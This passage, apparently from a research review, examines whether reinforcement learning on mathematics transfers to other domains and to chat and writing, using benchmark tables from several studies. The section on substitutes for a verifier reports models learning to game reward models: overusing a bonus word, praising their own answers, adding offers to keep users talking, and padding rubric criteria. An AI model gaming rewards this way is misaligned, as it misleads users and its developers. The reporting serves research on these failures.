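| MATH-500 | 84.2 | +2.9 | +0.5 | +1.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 27.9 | +4.0 | +1.7 | +4.4 |
| AMC 2023 | 68.3 | +0.5 | −1.7 | +0.5 |
| **Code** | | | | |
| HumanEval | 65.2 | +3.7 | −12.2 | −6.1 |
| MBPP | 47.4 | +4.0 | +6.6 | +1.9 |
| LiveCodeBench | 17.5 | +2.8 | −1.7 | +0.8 |
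| BigCodeBench | 11.2 | −0.3 | +14.1 | −1.2 |
| USACO | 5.2 | +0.3 | −5.2 | −1.6 |
| Codeforces | 2.4 | +1.0 | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| Polyglot | 0.0 | +1.3 | +0.9 | +0.9 |
| **Knowledge** | | | | |
| TabFact (claims about tables) | 66.8 | +1.0 | −0.4 | −1.0 |
| PubMedQA (medical research) | 61.6 | +2.0 | +4.6 | +2.0 |
| LegalBench (law) | 58.6 | −0.1 | +0.5 | −0.2 |
| FinBench (finance) | 52.0 | −7.3 | −4.8 | −10.6 |
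| MedQA (medical exams) | 26.1 | −2.8 | −3.9 | −4.0 |

Training on mathematics raised the study's weighted average score by 3.13 points in mathematics and lowered it by 1.81 points elsewhere. None of the three copies improved by a statistically significant amount outside its own domain.

The individual scores are more mixed. Training on mathematics raised scores on six of the seven programming tests, and the only substantial losses were on FinBench and MedQA. The simple average over the twelve tests outside mathematics rose by about half a point. FinBench and MedQA scores also fell after training on code, and fell most after training on knowledge questions, so their decline does not show a problem specific to training on mathematics. The model's MedQA score was close to chance before training, so MedQA is a poor test of its reasoning.

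The most striking evidence for the narrow view comes from the copy trained on knowledge questions. Its average reward rose by 71 per cent during training, so it clearly learned to answer the questions it practised, but its scores fell on four of the five knowledge tests. "Knowledge" is a loose category, and practice on one part of it did not help with the others.

Hu and colleagues repeated the mathematics training with a different algorithm, DAPO, and got a similar result (+3.96 in mathematics, −1.27 elsewhere). With a different starting model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, scores rose by 6.47 points in mathematics and 1.41 points elsewhere, both statistically significant. Training on mathematics therefore did help Llama outside mathematics, although the gap between the two figures is, as Hu and colleagues stress, similar to the gap for the Qwen model. Llama also improved on different benchmarks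 than Qwen did. Its MedQA score rose from 20.1 to 53.5 and its TabFact score from 55.3 to 66.2, while its MBPP score fell from 56.1 to 39.5. Better formatting may explain much of the MedQA gain, given the low starting score.

The significance tests also do not account for variation between training runs. They only estimate whether two particular models differ on questions like these. The published scores include another Qwen model with one pass of mathematics training, which scored 72.6 on MATH-500, compared with 87.1 for the copy in the table. A separate run or a change in scoring could have caused this 14.5-point difference, which is much larger than the effects under study.

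### Is transfer a one-way street?

Hu and colleagues also conclude from their two experiments that training on mathematics or code improves performance in the other but not in law, finance or medicine, while training on knowledge-intensive subjects improves both mathematics and code. Among the published models, those trained on mathematics, code or both gained 11.08 points in mathematics and 5.82 in code but lost 0.27 on the knowledge tests. For models trained on knowledge-intensive data, the paper reports gains of 21.40 points in mathematics and 12.16 in code.

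To explain the pattern, Hu and colleagues compared how a model reasons in each domain. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 1,470 problems, and GPT-4o labelled each step of its reasoning as planning, setting up, executing, verifying and so on. They then measured how much the mix of steps differed between domains, using the Jeffreys divergence:

- J(P, Q) = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) × ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Here pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of step type i in the two domains, and the divergence is zero when the mixes are identical. It was 0.18 between mathematics and code, 0.29 between mathematics and knowledge, and 0.69 between code and knowledge. Planning was more prominent in mathematics and code, and problem setup in knowledge questions.

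This fits the idea that a model transfers what it has learned to problems with a similar structure. The divergence cannot explain why transfer happens in only one direction, because it stays the same when P and Q are swapped. To explain this, Hu and colleagues suggest that unstructured reasoning includes structured reasoning, so practice on a messy legal question also exercises the skills that algebra needs.

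The evidence for this one-way benefit is thin. The two published models trained on finance scored lower in 17 of 22 comparisons across the eleven mathematics and code tests, which is hard to reconcile with average gains of 21 and 12 points. In the controlled experiment, the copy trained on knowledge questions improved on all four mathematics tests, but its largest gain, 4.4 points on AIME, is little more than one extra problem out of 30. Its programming scores rose on some tests and fell on others.

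The evidence that training on mathematics improves programming is stronger than the evidence for the reverse. Published models trained on code gained an average of 15.44 points in mathematics, but that figure includes the Absolute Zero models, whose starting scores are unreliable. In the controlled experiment, training on code lowered GSM8K scores by 4.7 points and barely changed scores on the other mathematics tests. Training on mathematics improved programming in both experiments.

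### Six domains in the Guru study

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, offer a different account of where transfer stops. They built Guru, a collection of about 92,000 checkable problems in six domains: mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles, simulation (predicting what a program will output without running it) and questions about tables. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B on 3,000 problems from one domain at a time, and another copy on all six sets combined (18,000 problems). Each row of the table shows one copy's gains in points.

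| Trained on | Math | Code | Science | Logic | Simulation | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 17.0 | 2.6 | 5.2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| Code | 5.9 | 9.3 | 7.2 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 3.7 |
| Science | 16.5 | 1.3 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Logic | 5.8 | 6.8 | 5.2 | 25.4 | 0.0 | 4.2 |
| Simulation | 13.4 | 5.8 | 7.7 | 4.4 | 8.0 | 8.7 |
| Tables | 11.5 | 4.6 | 6.2 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 23.2 |
| All six | 19.5 | 9.7 | 8.2 | 23.7 | 7.5 | 21.7 |

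Each single-domain copy was trained on the same number of problems, so the table allows a comparison between transfer and direct training. In code, training on mathematics produced 28 per cent of the gain from direct training. The figure was 19 per cent in simulation, 12 per cent on tables and 6 per cent in logic. No copy got worse on average in any domain. Transfer was common, but in logic, simulation and tables it usually produced much smaller gains than direct training.

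Mathematics and science, by contrast, also improved with training on other subjects. Training on science improved mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did, and science improved more from every other kind of training than from training on science. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to pre-training. Qwen's pre-training data included a great deal of mathematics, code and science, and almost any reinforcement learning helped the model use what it had learned. They note that earlier studies had improved mathematical performance even with wrong or random labels. In their account, logic puzzles and tables were less familiar, so the model had to learn new skills, which required training on problems of the same kind.

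Formatting could again explain some of the easy gains, since training started from a base model. Cheng and colleagues tried to limit this by training until scores levelled off and by repeating the experiment with a 32-billion-parameter model, which showed a very similar pattern. For each copy, they kept the checkpoint with the best average score across all domains, which favours transfer. They also found that selecting training problems of suitable difficulty raised scores within a domain but reduced transfer to others.

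Their explanation creates a problem for Karpathy's argument. The web is full of essays, advice and business plans, so if familiarity from pre-training governs transfer, training on mathematics might improve writing more easily than it improves logic puzzles. Cheng and colleagues did not test writing, and reading many mediocre plans may not teach a model to recognise a good one. But Karpathy's division between verifiable and unverifiable tasks does not explain the Guru results, because a verifier can check answers in all six domains.

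### Longer chains of thought

Zhou, Xu and colleagues came closer to the general-skill view in *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?* (2025), which compared five ways of teaching a model mathematics. Fine-tuning on short worked solutions lowered scores on six of eight general reasoning tests with each of two datasets, which supported the narrow view. Continued pre-training on mathematical text raised scores on six of the eight.

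By contrast, LIMO, a model trained on just 817 mathematics examples with long solutions that included self-checking, improved on all six non-mathematical tests in the comparison. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic-grid puzzles, its score rose from 26.4 to 44.5 per cent. On LogiQA, a test of reading and logic, its answers grew from about 400 tokens to 2,300, and its accuracy rose from 65.4 to 73.1 per cent.

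To check whether length mattered, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o shorten the solutions in the training data of a similar model, s1.1. Training on the long solutions had raised the LogiQA score to 73.9, but training on the short ones lowered it to 59.6. The questions were the same, so the benefit came from how the solutions were written rather than from their mathematical content.

Reinforcement learning on mathematics transferred less evenly. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 54.8 to 63.9 on LogiQA and from 79.8 to 91.4 on a programming test, but its score on graduate science questions stayed at 53.0. The 7-billion-parameter version gained 11.6 points on the science questions and almost nothing on LogiQA or programming.

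These results fit Ord's suggestion that much of the gain comes from using longer chains of thought. Thinking longer is a general habit that a model can learn from a few hundred mathematics problems. But a model needs to learn it only once, so further mathematics training may bring little improvement outside mathematics.

### Why the studies disagree

That distinction helps to reconcile the results of Hu and colleagues with those of Huan and colleagues, whose mathematics-trained model improved on all twelve tests. Huan and colleagues started from a base model. The distilled model in Hu's controlled experiment could already reason at length and answer in the expected form, so it had fewer transferable skills left to learn. It was also about a tenth of the size, with 1.5 billion parameters. A model that small knows little medicine, and better reasoning cannot supply the medical facts it lacks.

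The two studies used different tests, which widened the difference between their results. Huan and colleagues included graduate science questions, which reward careful deduction, while Hu and colleagues chose subjects that depend more on specialist knowledge. Both studies tested programming and found that training on mathematics helped.

None of these experiments tested open-ended judgment, which is a harder problem for the narrow view. Hu and colleagues call law, finance and medicine "unstructured", but their tests in those subjects have answer keys. MedQA, for example, consists of multiple-choice exam questions and doesn't test whether a model can advise a frightened patient whose symptoms fit three diseases. Supporters can argue that if training on mathematics doesn't even help with medical exams, it is unlikely to help with medical advice. This inference is weaker than it looks, because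 an exam question may depend on one remembered fact, while good advice can depend on noticing a contradiction or comparing alternatives, which are closer to what mathematics trains.

### How much extra training would transfer need?

*AI in 2025*, a year-in-review post on the forum LessWrong, concluded that transfer from tasks with a verifier to tasks without one "remains unclear even after two years of trying". In the discussion below the post, its author guessed that unverified tasks had improved, proportionally, less than 10 per cent as much as verified ones.

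Another participant guessed that a model would need to practise on 3 to 10 times as many olympiad problems as direct proof comparisons to become equally good at judging which of two proofs is clearer. He added that the ratio would not be constant because of diminishing returns. This is an informal guess with no experiment behind it, and it concerns two closely related tasks.

If the guess were right for open-ended work in general, developers with plenty of mathematics problems could mostly make up for weak transfer by training on more of them. Under Ord's lower plateau, extra problems would stop helping past a certain point, so no number of them would close the gap. In one relevant series of measurements by Hu and colleagues, a small model's gain in mathematics grew from 1.74 points after 100 steps of mathematics training to 4.72 after 1,200, while its change outside mathematics went from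 −0.31 to −1.47.

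## The view that the reward decides what improves

Supporters of this view agree that thinking before answering can improve an essay or a plan, but they doubt that a model will learn to think well about essays if its only reward comes from mathematics. A verifier doesn't measure how clear an explanation is, so a developer who wants clear explanations has to reward clarity directly.

This view and the narrow one both support training on open-ended tasks, but they differ on how that training would affect other tasks. If gains stay close to the training problems, training on chat requests should do little for mathematics. But if the reward decides what improves, chat training could help mathematics a good deal, because people tend to prefer correct answers and reward models trained on their preferences tend to score those answers higher.

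### Varying the prompts and the reward separately

Most comparisons of RLVR with RLHF change the prompts and the reward at the same time. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu, Dong and Shi varied them separately. Every run in their main experiment started from Qwen3-4B-Base, used PPO and made 15 passes through 5,000 prompts. The prompts came from three sources:

- Math: competition problems with a known answer.
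- Web: questions with a known answer from many subjects, mostly science and engineering.
- Chat: open-ended requests with no reference answer, such as a request for affordable places to stay in Hong Kong.

A verifier could score only the math and web prompts, while a reward model could score all three kinds.

The study measured chat quality with two common tests. In AlpacaEval 2, a model judge compares responses to 805 requests with those from GPT-4 Turbo, and the score is the percentage of wins, corrected for length. Arena-Hard works similarly, with 500 harder requests and an older version of GPT-4 for comparison. The study used Qwen2-72B-Instruct as the judge for both. In the mixed runs, half the prompts came from each source.

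| Prompts | Reward | MATH500 | AIME | HumanEval (code) | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | None | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Math | Verifier | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Web | Verifier | 77.6 | 12.1 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Math | Reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web | Reward model | 78.6 | 11.4 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
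| Math and chat | Verifier for math, reward model for chat | 81.0 | 14.1 | 81.7 | 46.5 | 76.3 |
| Math and chat | Reward model | 78.6 | 12.9 | 81.1 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

All seven trained models ended up within a few points of each other on MATH500 and AIME, but their AlpacaEval 2 scores range from 29.9 to 61.2. To see how much transfer there was, compare the gain from training on the other kind of task with the gain from direct training:

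- share of direct gain = (score after other training − starting score) / (score after direct training − starting score)

For RLVR on mathematics, the share is 45 per cent on AlpacaEval 2 (25.6 / 56.9) and 71 per cent on Arena-Hard (37.7 / 52.9). In the other direction, chat training produced 93 per cent of the direct gain on MATH500 (7.6 points against 8.2) and 61 per cent on AIME (4.0 against 6.6).

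A verifier alone produced about half the direct gain on one chat test and most of it on the other, so Yin and colleagues go too far in concluding that open-ended gains require a reward model. They have better evidence that the gains from a verifier level off. General-Reasoner-4B, an earlier model from the same base, trained with a verifier on 46 times as many web prompts and scored only 30.3 on AlpacaEval 2 and 65.0 on Arena-Hard. A copy that trained on just 1,000 chat prompts with the reward model reached 34.8 on AlpacaEval 2. In this setting, at least, adding more checkable questions could not make up for weak transfer.

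The 45 per cent figure depends on when training stops. After 10 passes instead of 15, the chat-trained model scored 45.1 on AlpacaEval 2 and the mathematics-trained model 29.7, which gives a share of 62 per cent. The share then fell because only the chat-trained model kept improving.

### The prompts matter as much as the reward

The table also contains a result that fits this view poorly. With math prompts, replacing the verifier with the reward model added only 4.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 1.6 on Arena-Hard. Keeping the reward model but replacing the math prompts with chat prompts added 26.9 and 13.6 points. With web prompts, replacing the verifier with the reward model made a larger difference than with math prompts, adding 12.7 and 7.8 points.

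A likely explanation is that a model can learn from a reward only when its own answers differ in what the reward measures. Solutions to a competition problem differ mainly in whether they are right, so a reward model has little else to score. Answers about where to stay in Hong Kong differ in relevance, detail and tone. What improves therefore depends on the prompts as well as the reward, and developers have to reward open-ended quality on prompts where it varies.

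The strong mathematics results from chat training support this view over the narrow one, because only 4.4 per cent of the chat prompts were about mathematics or statistics. Reasoning errors on MATH500 fell from 26.6 to 20.0 per cent of problems, while formatting errors were below 2 per cent both before and after, so better formatting does not explain the results. Yin and colleagues suggest that a good reward model has learned something about correctness.

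But Qwen models can improve at mathematics with almost any reward. In *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on open-ended prompts, using either random numbers or a reward model's scores as the reward. Its score on a mathematics test rose from 54.0 to 59.7 with random rewards and to 59.6 with the reward model. The 7-billion-parameter version did not improve with either. The reward made a large difference on open-ended tests, where the 3-billion-parameter model's average rose from 9.6 to 11.0 with random rewards and to 28.8 with the reward model. These results support the claim that open-ended gains depend on what developers reward, but weaken the claim that chat training teaches mathematical reasoning.

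### The order of training stages

Yin and colleagues also trained models in two stages, each with 5,000 prompts. They used the verifier for math and web prompts, and the reward model for chat.

| Training | MATH500 | AIME | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat only | 79.2 | 11.7 | 61.2 | 79.4 |
| Math, then chat | 83.2 | 14.7 | 48.8 | 80.3 |
| Web, then chat | 80.0 | 14.2 | 50.1 | 81.6 |
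| Chat, then math | 80.4 | 13.2 | 52.2 | 80.2 |
| Chat, then web | 79.6 | 12.2 | 60.4 | 78.7 |

Training on math first and chat second gave the best mathematics scores, although the two-stage models had twice as much training as the model in the top row. Adding a math stage after chat lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score by 9 points, while adding a stage of web questions lowered it by less than 1. The 9-point drop is probably real, since two runs of another configuration with different random seeds differed by only 1.5 points on this test.

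The two chat tests gave different estimates of how much the extra stage hurt chat performance. Arena-Hard scores stayed near 80 in every order, while AlpacaEval 2 scores ranged from 48.8 to 61.2. A developer who looked only at Arena-Hard would conclude that the verifier did no harm.

### How much of the gain is learning to answer at all?

Base models tend to keep writing past the answer, which also affects their scores on chat tests. On Arena-Hard, 25.6 per cent of Qwen3-4B-Base's responses ran on to the 4,096-token limit. After RLVR on mathematics, only 3.2 per cent did. A judge will usually mark down a response that runs on like this, so training with a verifier can raise chat scores just by making the model more likely to stop when it has answered.

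Most of the transfer came in the first five passes through the data, which fits this explanation. The mathematics-trained model scored 3.0 on AlpacaEval 2 after one pass, 27.2 after five and 29.9 after fifteen.

If transfer is mostly learning to answer, it should be smaller in models that can already hold a conversation. The table shows the same calculation for four more starting models. The third row comes from Jiang and colleagues, who averaged five tests of chat and instruction following. The last two rows come from Bhaskar and colleagues, whose starting model had already learned from example answers. WildBench, their other chat test, is scored from −100 to 100.

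| Starting model | Test | Start | After math RLVR | After direct training | Share of direct gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | AlpacaEval 2 | 14.2 | 35.6 | 63.6 | 43% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Arena-Hard | 45.6 | 69.0 | 85.1 | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-3B (base) | Average of five | 9.6 | 22.6 | 31.1 | 60% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | AlpacaEval 2 | 20.8 | 23.3 | 35.1 | 17% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Arena-Hard | 26.0 | 27.2 | 45.9 | 6% |
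| Llama-3.1-8B (fine-tuned) | AlpacaEval 2 | 29.7 | 28.5 | 52.3 | −5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (fine-tuned) | WildBench | −1.6 | −1.8 | 38.1 | about 0 |

Transfer was large in the base models and small or absent in the others. This is some of the best evidence for the view, because developers of commercial models usually want to improve a model that already writes competently, not teach a raw base model to finish its answers.

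Supporters of the general-skill view can reasonably reply that the Llama models learned too little mathematical reasoning to transfer much. The base models in the table are all Qwen and the others are all Llama, and Llama also gained little at mathematics. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct rose only from 43.6 to 46.8 on MATH500, and the fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B from 18.8 to 24.7. The missing experiment would use RLVR alone to produce a large gain in mathematics in a competent chat model, then give that model the same chat tests.

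### Thinking helps when the reward is for chat

The second half of the view is that a chain of thought does help with open-ended tasks once developers reward the final response. Bhaskar and colleagues tested this with a method called RL with Model-rewarded Thinking (RLMT). It has the same objective as RLHF, but the model writes a chain of thought before responding, and the reward model scores the final response.

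The training prompts were about 7,500 real user requests. For each thinking model, the team trained a matching model in the same way but without the chain of thought. Some pairs began with supervised fine-tuning on about 6,000 examples, for which Gemini 2.5 Flash had written both a plan and a response. In these pairs, the model without the chain of thought was fine-tuned only on the responses. Other pairs went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

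The table shows the results with GRPO. The chat score is an average of three tests, and the writing score comes from a test in which GPT-4.1 grades 96 story chapters.

| Starting model | Chat, no thinking | Chat, thinking | Writing, no thinking | Writing, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **With fine-tuning first** | | | | |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.1 | 35.4 | 84.2 | 80.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.0 | 34.7 | 60.9 | 65.7 |
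| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 35.8 | 44.0 | 83.6 | 84.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 31.8 | 39.2 | 72.6 | 75.6 |
| **Without fine-tuning** | | | | |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.8 | 15.6 | 47.5 | 49.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.5 | 29.0 | 50.7 | 54.0 |

Thinking raised chat scores in all six pairs, by 3.3 to 8.2 points (the paper's summary gives 3 to 7). The reward had a larger effect. Before reinforcement learning, the fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B without thinking averaged 7.1 on the chat tests. Reinforcement learning with the reward model raised its average to 32.1, and thinking added another 3.3 points.

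In the first two pairs, the thinking models already led by 4.4 and 6.8 points after fine-tuning, so reinforcement learning did not widen the gap. The runs without fine-tuning are clearer evidence because asking the base model to think made its answers slightly worse at first, and the thinking models gained their lead of more than 5 points only during training.

Creative writing gave mixed results. Thinking helped in five pairs, in one case by less than a point, and cost Llama-3.1-8B 3.3 points. With ArmoRM, a weaker reward model, it cost the same Llama model 7.9 points, even though its chat average rose by 6. The same chain of thought can thus help or hurt depending on what the reward model recognises. (Later studies with human readers give better evidence about prose.)

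RLMT also changed how the best model planned. Before RLMT, the fine-tuned version tended to lay out sections in order and follow a checklist. Afterward, it more often listed the constraints in the request, grouped related ideas, and went back to revise earlier parts of the plan. Supporters of the general-skill view expect models to learn similar habits from mathematics, but this model learned them from rewards for chat.

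### Models trained on mathematics

Bhaskar and colleagues also compared their models with four reasoning models trained on mathematics. They report that the mathematics-trained models trailed by 10 to 25 points, averaged over the chat and writing tests. In their results, the gap for individual pairs ranges from 5 to 46 points.

This comparison provides less evidence about RLVR than it appears to, because three of the four models, two DeepSeek-R1 distillations and OpenThinker2-7B, learned by imitating another model's solutions. Huan and colleagues found that such imitation can damage a model's other abilities. Only SimpleRL-Zoo was trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics from a base model, Qwen2.5-7B. Its four scores average 25.5, compared with about −5 for the base model and 35.3 for the RLMT model trained directly from that base. SimpleRL-Zoo therefore achieved about three-quarters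 of the gain from direct training, in line with the results for the other base models, although the two runs had different training budgets. In creative writing, the two models scored almost the same, at 53.2 and 54.0.

### DeepSeek-R1 stage by stage

*DeepSeek-R1* gives scores for R1-Zero, for three intermediate models and for the finished R1, which allows a similar comparison in a much larger model.

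| Test | R1-Zero | After cold start | After first RL stage | After second supervised stage | Finished R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| Codeforces rating | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| IF-Eval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| Arena-Hard | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

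R1-Zero and the finished R1 are within 2 points on AIME but 63 points apart on AlpacaEval 2. Some of the AlpacaEval gap comes from R1-Zero mixing languages, but the results show that models with similar mathematical skill can differ widely in chat quality.

In two of the steps, the team continued training the same model, so the scores before and after can be compared directly. The first reinforcement learning stage, on reasoning problems, raised AIME by 15 points and AlpacaEval 2 by 5.7 but lowered Arena-Hard by 3.8. The final stage, the only one with preference rewards, raised AlpacaEval 2 by 25.5 points, Arena-Hard by 16.7 and AIME by only 1.7. The two supervised stages each restarted from the base model, so the changes in their columns also reflect different example data. Still, a model trained on the cold start's few thousand rewritten solutions scored about twice as high as R1-Zero on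 AlpacaEval 2.

These results favour the view, with two reservations. The final stage also contained verifiable problems, so its gains may not all come from the preference rewards. DeepSeek also trained its helpfulness reward model on preferences it collected with Arena-Hard's judging prompt, so the final stage trained the model for something close to the test.

### Substitutes for a verifier

If open-ended quality needs a reward, the practical problem is building a good one, because an ordinary reward model is easy to exploit. Bhaskar and colleagues showed this by adding a bonus whenever a response contained the word "absolutely". After 70 training steps, it appeared in 96 per cent of the thinking model's responses and 19 per cent of its partner's, and by step 100 both were at about 95 per cent. With the normal reward, both models learned to praise their own answers and to end with offers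 designed to keep the user talking, and the thinking model did so more.

A reward model can also miss violations of simple instructions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 75.6 on IFEval, which checks instructions such as "do not use commas", but 57.1 after fine-tuning and RLMT. The team attributes the drop to the reward model's difficulty in detecting whether a response followed such instructions.

Researchers have tried several replacements that bring open-ended training closer to RLVR.

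#### Rubrics

A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for one prompt. A model judge decides which criteria a response meets, and the reward is the combined weight of those criteria divided by the combined weight of all the criteria. Suppose a question about a child's fever has three criteria: the answer says when to see a doctor (weight 5), gives a safe dose of medicine (3) and uses plain language (2). An answer that meets the first and last gets a reward of 7/10.

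Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). They measured how often a panel of three leading models unanimously rejected a criterion that the training judge had just begun to credit. With the weak judge, this share rose during training from 39 to 65 per cent on medical questions and from 63 to 75 per cent on scientific ones. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15 and 28 per cent.

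The difference also showed up on HealthBench, a separate medical test. The model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the other model kept improving. The weak judge's reward kept rising, so a developer watching only the reward would not have known when to stop training.

Both judges tended to err by giving credit when a response met only part of a criterion, merely implied a required statement, or was on the right topic but did not make the specific point. A better judge made fewer of these errors but in the same proportions.

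The more serious problem remained even with the strong judge. Judges with the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the model from before training. The trained responses covered more points but were less accurate, concise and relevant. A rubric that mostly lists things to include will reward a response for including them, even if the response is worse in other ways.

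*Rubric Dropout* (2026) gives the example of a model that always satisfies the criterion "well-organized" by opening every answer with a tidy bulleted summary. It proposes leaving out a random selection of criteria at each training step, so that a fixed template earns reward less reliably. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs faulty rubrics before training starts. To study the problem itself, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, plant known biases in a judge so that they can see when a model begins to exploit them.

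#### Reference answers

Jiang and colleagues replace the judge with a comparison against good example answers. A language model picks out the key points of each example and the keywords that express them. During training, a program finds those keywords in the response and compares their order with the example's:

- content score = length of the longest sequence common to both lists / length of the longer list

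If the example has the keywords fever, rest, fluids, doctor, and the response has fever, fluids, rest, doctor, the longest sequence they share in order has three words, so the score is 3/4. A response that went through the list twice would score 4/8, so repetition lowers the score. Small programs also check style, such as length and formatting, and the final reward is the average of the content and style scores.

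On Qwen2.5-3B, this method reached an average of 31.1 on the five open-ended tests, compared with 28.8 for a reward model and 28.3 for a rubric judge. Supervised fine-tuning on ten times as many examples reached 30.5, so the advantage over plain imitation was small. When the researchers used a count of keywords as the reward, the model wrote very long answers to include them all, and the average fell to 17.8.

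The example answers came from GPT-4o-mini, so the reward measures how closely a response resembles that model's answers. An excellent response that takes a different approach can score badly.

#### Multiple choice

*Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) uses data in which someone has marked one of two responses as better. The model reads the request and both responses, reasons, and chooses A or B. A verifier checks the choice against the recorded preference.

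This trains the model to judge answers, but it also improved the model's own answers. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B averaged 40.76 on seven tests, compared with 37.47 after ordinary training with a reward model. Nearly half the difference came from AlpacaEval 2. For Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which does not write a long chain of thought, the advantage was only 0.50. The result supports Brown's suggestion that thinking helps when good answers are easier to recognise than to produce.

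A model can earn the full reward by answering with a single letter, and models trained only on these questions began to write very short responses. Zhang and colleagues countered this by adding a small amount of training with an ordinary reward model. The method therefore still depends on a reward model, and a model trained on its answer key learns which answers the annotators preferred.

### Shared tastes

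The main weakness in the case for this view is that the training reward and the test may favour the same things. A reward model trained on preferences and a model judge may both give higher scores to thorough, well-formatted answers. If so, training with the reward model will raise the test score even if the answers are no more useful, and the measured advantage over RLVR will be too large.

Yin and colleagues checked for this effect by using a different judge and by correcting for length and formatting. The chat-trained model led in both checks, so the direction of the result looks secure, but the size of the lead depends on the judge. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the judge, the chat-trained model's lead over the mathematics-trained one shrank from 31.3 points to 13.0 on AlpacaEval 2 and from 15.2 to 7.7 on Arena-Hard. The chat-trained model also wrote longer answers, with a median of 729 tokens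 on AlpacaEval 2 against 434 to 440 for the models trained with a verifier. After a statistical correction for length and formatting on Arena-Hard, it still led by 77.0 to 62.8.

Human readers would be a better check, but few studies have used them. Bhaskar and colleagues ranked responses to 50 WildBench requests without knowing which model had written them, and preferred the thinking model to its partner 62 per cent of the time. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in eight.

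Even a perfect measure of chat preference would leave out much of what open-ended judgment involves. A reader comparing two business plans can say which is clearer and more convincing, but the better-written plan may rest on a bad estimate of demand. Nobody in these studies acted on the advice or waited to see whether a plan worked. A reward for what readers like could even make judgment worse if it teaches a model to sound confident about close choices. It is also unclear whether learned judges could train a model to judge better than the people whose preferences they copy.

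The evidence for this view is therefore strongest for qualities that a reader can see in a response, such as relevance, completeness and tone. The view also implies that preference training, like RLVR on mathematics, may fall short in improving the soundness of decisions, because neither reward measures soundness.

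## Whether reasoning models write better

OpenAI published some of the first evidence in September 2024, when it announced o1-preview, an early version of o1. Human trainers compared how o1-preview and GPT-4o, OpenAI's existing chat model, responded to difficult open-ended prompts, and voted for the response they preferred without knowing which model had written it. OpenAI reports that o1-preview won by a large margin in data analysis, coding and mathematics, but that the trainers did not prefer it on some natural-language tasks. *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, identifies the weak category as "personal writing" and says the trainers preferred GPT-4o there.

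The text of the announcement gives only the direction of these results and omits how many prompts the trainers saw and whether OpenAI corrected for length. In public votes on the comparison site Chatbot Arena after the launch, o1-preview showed similar strengths, doing especially well in mathematics, programming and complex prompts. However, The Decoder noted that the model had received just under 3,000 votes.

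### A blind test of short stories

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) describes a more careful comparison. The researchers chose seven English and psychology undergraduates from 70 applicants as readers, partly for their experience of reviewing short stories. Three match-ups each paired a reasoning model with an older or simpler model from the same company, and both models wrote a story for each of 20 premises. The readers saw the two stories side by side, in random order and without the models' names, and had to choose one. This gave 60 pairs of stories in total and 140 votes per match-up.

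DeepSeek-R1 won 42.9 per cent of the votes against DeepSeek-V3, a chat model built on the same base. GPT-5 won 60.0 per cent against GPT-4o when its reasoning length was set automatically by the model, and 62.9 per cent on a setting that made its reasoning roughly one and a half times as long. None of these results differs significantly from an even split. The test could reliably detect a difference of about 13 points, so it could easily have missed a modest advantage.

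Neither comparison isolates the effect of RLVR. GPT-5 and GPT-4o differ in many ways that OpenAI has not disclosed. R1 and V3 are a closer match, but DeepSeek also trained R1 on writing examples and with preference rewards. That training should have helped R1's fiction, which makes it more surprising that R1 did not beat V3.

Story length does not seem to explain the results. R1's stories were about 95 words longer than V3's, but readers did not favour the longer story in those pairs. Sentence length may have mattered more. GPT-5's sentences were on average 6.5 words shorter than GPT-4o's, and across all the pairs readers tended to prefer the story with shorter sentences. GPT-5's lead may therefore be partly due to style.

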